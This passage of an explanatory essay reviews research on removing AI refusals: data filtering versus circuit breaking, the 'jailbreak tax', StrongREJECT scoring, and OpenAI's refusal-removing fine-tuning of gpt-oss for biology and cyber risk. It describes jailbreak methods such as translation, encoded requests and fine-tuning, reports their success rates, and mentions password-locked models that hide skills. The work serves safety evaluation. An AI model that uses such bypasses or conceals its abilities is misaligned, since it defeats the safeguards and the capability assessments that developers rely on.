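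The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On the proxy questions, they did no better than chance when the researchers scored each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when shown all the options together, but models can raise their scores on multiple-choice tests by guessing from the options. In the original version of this test, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, though some clues may have remained.

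The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts a model's activations when an unwanted subject comes up. Before any tampering, both methods kept proxy knowledge out of the models' answers about equally well. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on unrelated Wikipedia articles. The knowledge soon returned in the models with circuit breaking, but the filtered models didn't improve.

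This comparison is some of the best evidence that refused knowledge is still in the model. Unrelated Wikipedia articles can't have taught either model the missing biology, so where the knowledge came back, it must already have been in the weights. The same training didn't bring it back in the filtered models, whose weights didn't contain it.

Fine-tuning on relevant material is a harder test, because it supplies the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this, using about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier defences applied after pretraining had generally failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large number, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands. They expect the shortage of good training text to be the greater obstacle for an attacker. The harmless proxy documents and questions they used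 had cost their creators more than $200,000, and dangerous material would presumably be harder to collect.

The argument that refused knowledge is still in the model therefore fails when the model never acquired that knowledge. It is uncertain how far this applies to leading models, because the models in the experiment were small, had no training as assistants and weren't competitive even with others of their size.

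Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. Other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on how much precise knowledge a behaviour needs. A model can be rude, or agree to help with a crime, without having been trained on any particular document. A model that refuses to write insults or hate speech could almost certainly still produce them, but we learn little from this about its knowledge.

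### Related facts and supplied documents

A model might also work out a correct answer that it never learned. For example, a model that has never read the date of a treaty could narrow it down from the years when its signatories held office. Deeb and Roger exclude such cases from their definition of deletion, which applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. They can exclude these cases when the facts are dates, but much scientific knowledge follows from other scientific knowledge.

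Filtering can't remove everything that would help a model work out the missing facts without also removing much of ordinary science. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models retained school and college biology but failed to reconstruct the missing facts from it, at least when they weren't given answer options. But these were small models answering short questions. A leading model that can reason for many pages might get further, and the experiment doesn't show how far.

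Whether the model "had" the knowledge in such a case is partly a matter of definition. Under Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure, the model would qualify, because a short prompt would be enough to get the answer, whether the model looks it up in its weights or derives it. That distinction usually won't matter to someone worried about misuse, but it should matter to a developer choosing a safeguard, because filtering out a fact doesn't stop a model from deriving it.

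A document in the prompt can also supply the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave them to the models with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well with the abstracts, but models with circuit breaking did badly even then, so the researchers recommend using the two defences together. None of the defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the relevant text.

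Many assistants can now search the web. If a model searches after its refusals are removed and then answers correctly, the answer may have come from a web page rather than from its weights. A tester who wants to know what is in the weights has to turn search off.

O'Brien and colleagues think a model adds little danger when it relies on search, because a person could use the same search engine. This is reasonable for simple facts. But they wrote their questions to be easy for a non-expert who has the abstract, so their results don't show whether a filtered model could explain a paper that its user would not have understood alone.

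## Whether removing refusal reveals, creates or damages capabilities

Some ways of bypassing refusals make a model worse at the task, so it may answer a question badly even if the original model had the knowledge to answer it. Further training can instead give the model abilities it never had. Testing a model after removing its refusals can therefore understate or overstate what the original model could do.

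### Answers that comply but don't help

Early jailbreak research often counted any answer other than a refusal as a success. For example, Yong and colleagues reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time, and they printed the start of what looked like bomb-making instructions. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this result and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. GPT-4's full responses contained no usable information about explosives.

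To measure usefulness as well as willingness, they assembled 313 forbidden requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. A language model then scored each answer:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that is neither specific nor convincing scores 0, the same as a refusal. The researchers compared several scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 answers. Scores from a simple search for refusal phrases were too high by 0.48 on average, compared with 0.01 for the new method. But the formula doesn't rate accuracy separately, so a detailed and confident answer could score well even if it was wrong.

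Souly and colleagues tried 37 bypass methods on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, and most scored poorly. A poor score might mean that a model was still reluctant, or that the bypass had made it less able to answer. To separate these explanations, they tested the same methods where there was no reluctance to overcome. One experiment used Dolphin, a model that other people had already retrained to remove its safety training, and the other gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions. In both, the methods that were best at overcoming refusals tended to lower answer quality the most.

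Yet an attacker who tried every method and kept the best answer to each request would have scored at least 0.95 on all three models. This figure is probably a little high, because keeping the highest of many scores favors answers the grader overrated. The requests were also easy by design. Still, the models could apparently answer nearly all of them, even though most bypasses got poor answers.

### The jailbreak tax

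It is hard to measure how much a bypass reduces a model's ability on dangerous questions, because marking the answers takes an expert and outsiders rarely have an unrestricted version of the model for comparison. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They told some models in the system prompt not to answer biology or maths questions, and trained others to refuse them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they rewrote school maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, which triggered the model's existing refusals.

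The rewriting might have made the problems harder in itself. As a check, the researchers produced another version about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model could solve in that form. They then applied eight kinds of bypass and calculated what they called the jailbreak tax:

tax = (accuracy without the refusals − accuracy through the bypass) / accuracy without the refusals

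If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly without refusal training and 62% through a bypass, the tax is (80 − 62) / 80 = 22.5%. The 62% covers only the questions that the model answered through the bypass, so a bypass that rarely works can still have a low tax.

The tax, meaning the share of accuracy lost, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems, and the most damaging bypass in that test reduced its accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. The tax for Claude 3.5 Haiku was up to 26%. Methods that got past refusals equally often could have very different taxes, and the tax was not consistently higher on harder maths problems than on easy ones.

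One of the problems asked how much more cargo one worker earned than another after 20 shipments. The model correctly answered 20 kilograms in the harmless version, but refused when the cargo was contraband. After a bypass, it explained its answer in detail, but it divided the shipments wrongly between the worker's pay rates and answered 7 kilograms. A reader who didn't check the arithmetic would have taken this for a successful jailbreak.

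The refusals had left the models' ability intact, and the more elaborate bypasses interfered with it. When Nikolić and colleagues overrode the instruction not to answer, the models lost no accuracy, and they kept most of it when retrained to answer. However, the researchers had added most of these refusals themselves, sometimes with a single instruction. A developer's full safety training changes a model much more, so it could do damage that this experiment would not reveal.

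### More capable models and the tax

Nikolić and colleagues also compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, and found that the jailbreak tax was about as large for the larger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found instead that more capable models lost less accuracy. The study tested 28 bypass methods, most of them from experienced testers attacking real safeguards, on Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. On five sets of harmless biology questions, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to reason at length.

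The two studies may disagree because they used different bypasses. Most of the methods in the Anthropic study disguise the request in some kind of code. The weaker models often failed to decode it, but a more capable model can. In the earlier study, the highest jailbreak taxes came from methods in which another language model rewrites the prompt. The researchers told that model not to change the question itself, but if the rewriting still lost or confused something, a more capable target model would be no better able to recover it.

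Even in the Anthropic study, performance fell more on some tasks than others. Averaged over all the models, it fell 21.8% on the set of questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that relied most on memory. In a small, preliminary test on a longer, multi-step task, the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 fell 40% under a selection of the methods. That task may better reflect how a serious attacker would use a model.

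Zhu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that developers should not rely on the jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe to release. With the strongest attack they tried, at least 92% of a small set of harmful biology requests got past Anthropic's classifiers, and Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy on the harmless questions. The study is limited because it covers one family of models and most of the attacks it tested fail against current classifiers. But its conclusion is easier to believe because Anthropic would have had more reason to welcome the opposite result.

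A bypass can uncover what is already in a model, but it can also affect how well the model performs, because its wording becomes part of the problem the model has to solve and may make it harder. A bad answer obtained through a bypass is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, especially if the tester tried only one method.

### Training that removes refusals and adds skills

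Someone who can change a model's weights can remove its refusals and also try to make it more capable. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed the attacker had good training software, the expertise to collect specialist data and millions of dollars to spend on computing. They trained the model to stop refusing, then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

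Training the model not to refuse brought its refusal rate close to zero without lowering its scores on general tests. This suggests that removing refusals by training doesn't have to damage a model's capabilities the way many jailbreak prompts do.

The effects of removing refusals and adding training are easiest to separate in cybersecurity, because the released model never refused the cyber tests. Any improvement had to come from something other than removing refusals. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking challenges of school, college or uncategorised difficulty, then tested it on professional ones. Its score rose by less than the margin of error. No version completed any of the simulated attacks on whole computer networks without hints.

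Wallace and colleagues think that the model's weaknesses were mostly general ones, such as managing its time badly and abandoning promising approaches too early. It had already been trained heavily on these skills before release, so a little more training made no clear difference. Their training challenges also didn't include any previously unknown flaws in real software. The result is good evidence that this training added little to this model, but a larger effort or a less thoroughly trained starting model might have produced a different result.

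In biology the effects are mixed. The released model scored roughly zero on one set of long questions about creating biological threats because it always refused. The fully trained version scored higher than the experts' level of about 20%. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the versions with only their refusals removed could also put together information on every stage of the process, so removing refusals was enough to get substantial answers without the extra biology training. But these versions could browse the web, so some of the information may have come from there.

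The other biology tests asked mostly harmless questions that the model seldom refused, so improvements on those must have come from the added training or the web browser. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology model's overall gains to the end of refusals and to browsing, so new biological skill accounts for a smaller share. They also built a set of faulty laboratory procedures to train the model to find mistakes, the skill in which it was furthest behind experts, but it still did not reach their level.

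OpenAI was judging its own work on a model it wanted to release, so outside checks matter here. It asked METR and SecureBio, two organisations that test AI models, and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. One change was to report failures caused by refusals separately from other failures. Otherwise, a reader could mistake a model that had stopped refusing for one that had learned biology.

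### If any change counts as elicitation

The triviality objection is that it is too broad to say a model has a capability whenever some change to its weights would bring it out. By that definition, a network with random weights has every capability that any network of the same design could have, because the right changes would turn it into that network. All of pretraining would count as elicitation, and the definition would not help a developer work out which models are dangerous, because every model would meet it.

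Language models give at least a tiny probability to a huge number of texts, as Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, so giving the right answer some probability isn't enough to show that a model already has a capability. Requiring the capability to appear without any change to the weights would be too strict, since a password-locked model that recovers its skill after training on one demonstration plainly had the skill before.

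Li and Liu propose a middle position. They define a model's "accessible support" as the behaviours it can practically produce with limited sampling, searching and training. Training that makes these behaviours more reliable is elicitation, and training that adds new ones is creation. They allow that the boundary depends on the budget, so a behaviour could be within reach for a government but not for a hobbyist.

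Their mathematics helps to explain why a large improvement need not mean a new ability. In reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point, the ideal result for two possible responses a and b is:

log [q(a) / q(b)] = log [p(a) / p(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)] / β

Here p is a response's probability before training, q is its probability afterwards, R is its reward, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model near its starting point. Let a be a competent answer and b a refusal that is initially 500 times as likely. The first term on the right is then about −6.2. If the answer's reward is 1 point higher than the refusal's and β is 0.1, the second term is 10. The total is 3.8, which makes the answer about 44 times as likely as the refusal after training, although the model could already produce it before. If the answer's original probability had been exactly zero, it would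 have stayed at zero whatever the reward.

The equation also suggests a difference between removing refusals and training for skill. If the reward is for complying, competent and incompetent answers receive the same reward, so the second term is zero when we compare them, and the competent answer becomes no more likely relative to the incompetent one. Rewarding correct answers instead makes competent answers relatively more likely. Real training only approximates this ideal, and changing the weights for one purpose can have side effects. But the equation gives a reason to expect that training a model merely to comply will mostly reveal the ability it already has.

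### Telling elicitation from creation

The amount of data needed might help distinguish eliciting an ability a model already has from teaching it a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that someone with few resources may be able to elicit an ability that is already latent in a model. But accuracy can rise with more data in either case, so a rising score doesn't show which is happening.

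Any limit on data also has to depend on the task, because a short recipe takes far less data to teach than a broad skill. Training can improve a model with little data but an enormous amount of computing. For example, a model can practise against an automatic checker for weeks without seeing anyone else's solutions, and may become much better at the task. It would be odd to say that the model had that level of skill from the start.

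Researchers can also check whether the improvement extends to material outside the training data. As Jain and colleagues explain, a model may do well on its training examples by picking up an accidental clue in them. Such a clue doesn't help elsewhere, so an improvement confined to those examples is little evidence of a broader ability, old or new. When the improvement extends to independent facts, as in a relearning test, the model must already have had information about them.

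With skills, practice on one problem helps with the next, so improvement on new problems could come from either elicitation or successful teaching. In OpenAI's cyber experiment, the model hardly improved on the professional challenges. As far as those challenges could measure, the training neither taught it much general hacking skill nor drew out much hidden skill.

One can also look for occasional successes before the training. By the earlier formula for k independent tries, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, a model that succeeds 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 tries, but someone who asked only once would probably conclude that it couldn't do the task. If training then raises the success rate to 90%, it has made an existing ability far more reliable. It will still look like a new ability to a user, who may not want to read a hundred answers.

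A hundred failures in a row don't prove that a model's success rate is zero. A model with a true success rate of 3% will fail 100 times in a row in about one of every 20 such tests. Repeated tries may also share the same mistake, so Wallace and colleagues replace k in the formula with k raised to a power α. If α is 0.5, a hundred tries count as only ten independent ones, and the chance in our example falls from 87% to about 18%. They estimate from their own results that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones.

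A model can also seem capable by guessing. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. Occasional successes are convincing evidence of ability only if the answer is long enough, or the working clear enough, to rule out guessing.

A model that declines every request has an observed success rate of zero, however good its answers would have been. A tester has to measure the earlier success rate in some other way, for example on harmless questions that need the same skill, or on a version that has lost its refusals without any training in the subject. OpenAI's study included such a version. Comparing it with the version that was also trained in the subject is a much better way to look for new abilities than comparing that trained version with the released model.

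### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers disagreed in 2025 about whether reinforcement learning creates new reasoning abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by rewarding correct answers. The trained versions did better when each model had one try at a problem, but with many tries the base models caught up and often solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly helped models find, in fewer tries, solutions they could already produce.

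Training can raise a model's score on a single try while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any try. With 100 independent tries at each problem, it will solve nearly all ten. After training, the model always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four. Its average score with one try has risen from 5% to 60%, but with 100 tries it still solves only six problems, fewer than the base model.

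*ProRL* (short for prolonged reinforcement learning), a paper by Nvidia researchers, argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon and relied too heavily on maths, which models had already practised a lot. The researchers trained a small model for much longer and on more varied problems. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model had failed on every try. On some others, particularly in maths, training did not expand what the model could do, as Yue and colleagues had also reported.

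The two findings are compatible. No finite number of failures proves that the base model could never have succeeded, but if it fails hundreds of times and the trained model succeeds regularly, the training has, for practical purposes, added something. Li and Liu ask whether the particular training brought new solutions within reach, so their approach can accommodate both results. They expect reinforcement learning to create capabilities mainly when it is combined with something that helps the model get through unlikely intermediate steps, such as searching over partial solutions, rewarding useful steps or using tools.

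People use reinforcement learning both to remove refusals and to improve a model's skills. A short round that rewards compliance probably reveals what the model could already do, while a long round of practice on difficult biology or hacking problems might create an ability. This distinction holds even if the same person does both and publishes the result as one "uncensored" model.

### Whose capability it is

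A change can reveal an ability the weights already had and still give the product built from them a new one. Fable 5's weights could already find software flaws, but the product refused to look for them until Amazon's researchers reworded their request. Capability gain measures what the change lets users do that they couldn't already do with their other tools.

| Change | Ability of the weights | Ability of the system in use | Ability of the user |
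|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording gets Fable 5 to find flaws it had refused to look for | Already there | New | Little new if other available models find the same flaws |
| Training removes gpt-oss's refusals and little else | Mostly already there | New | Little new if another open-weight model answers as well |
| The altered model also gets a web browser | Unchanged by the browser | May be new | Depends on what the user could have found alone |
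| Long training teaches the model a skill it lacked | New | New | New for those who can pay for the training or download the result |

OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss in large part because of how it compared with other tools. On most of the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues found that some other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss, so they expected the release to add little to what an attacker could do. They also warned against relying on this comparison alone, because a series of releases could each add very little to the one before and together give the public a dangerous ability.

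How useful a model's answers are also depends on whether the user can check them. A bypass that makes a model much less accurate may still be useful to a programmer, who can test each answer. For someone who can't check a laboratory procedure, a model that is right 62% of the time may be worse than no model, even if the same weights could give right answers 80% of the time.

A model's usefulness to an attacker also depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues think a well-funded attacker searching open-source code for flaws in private could make hundreds of attempts. The same model would be far less useful against a live system, where hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the defenders.
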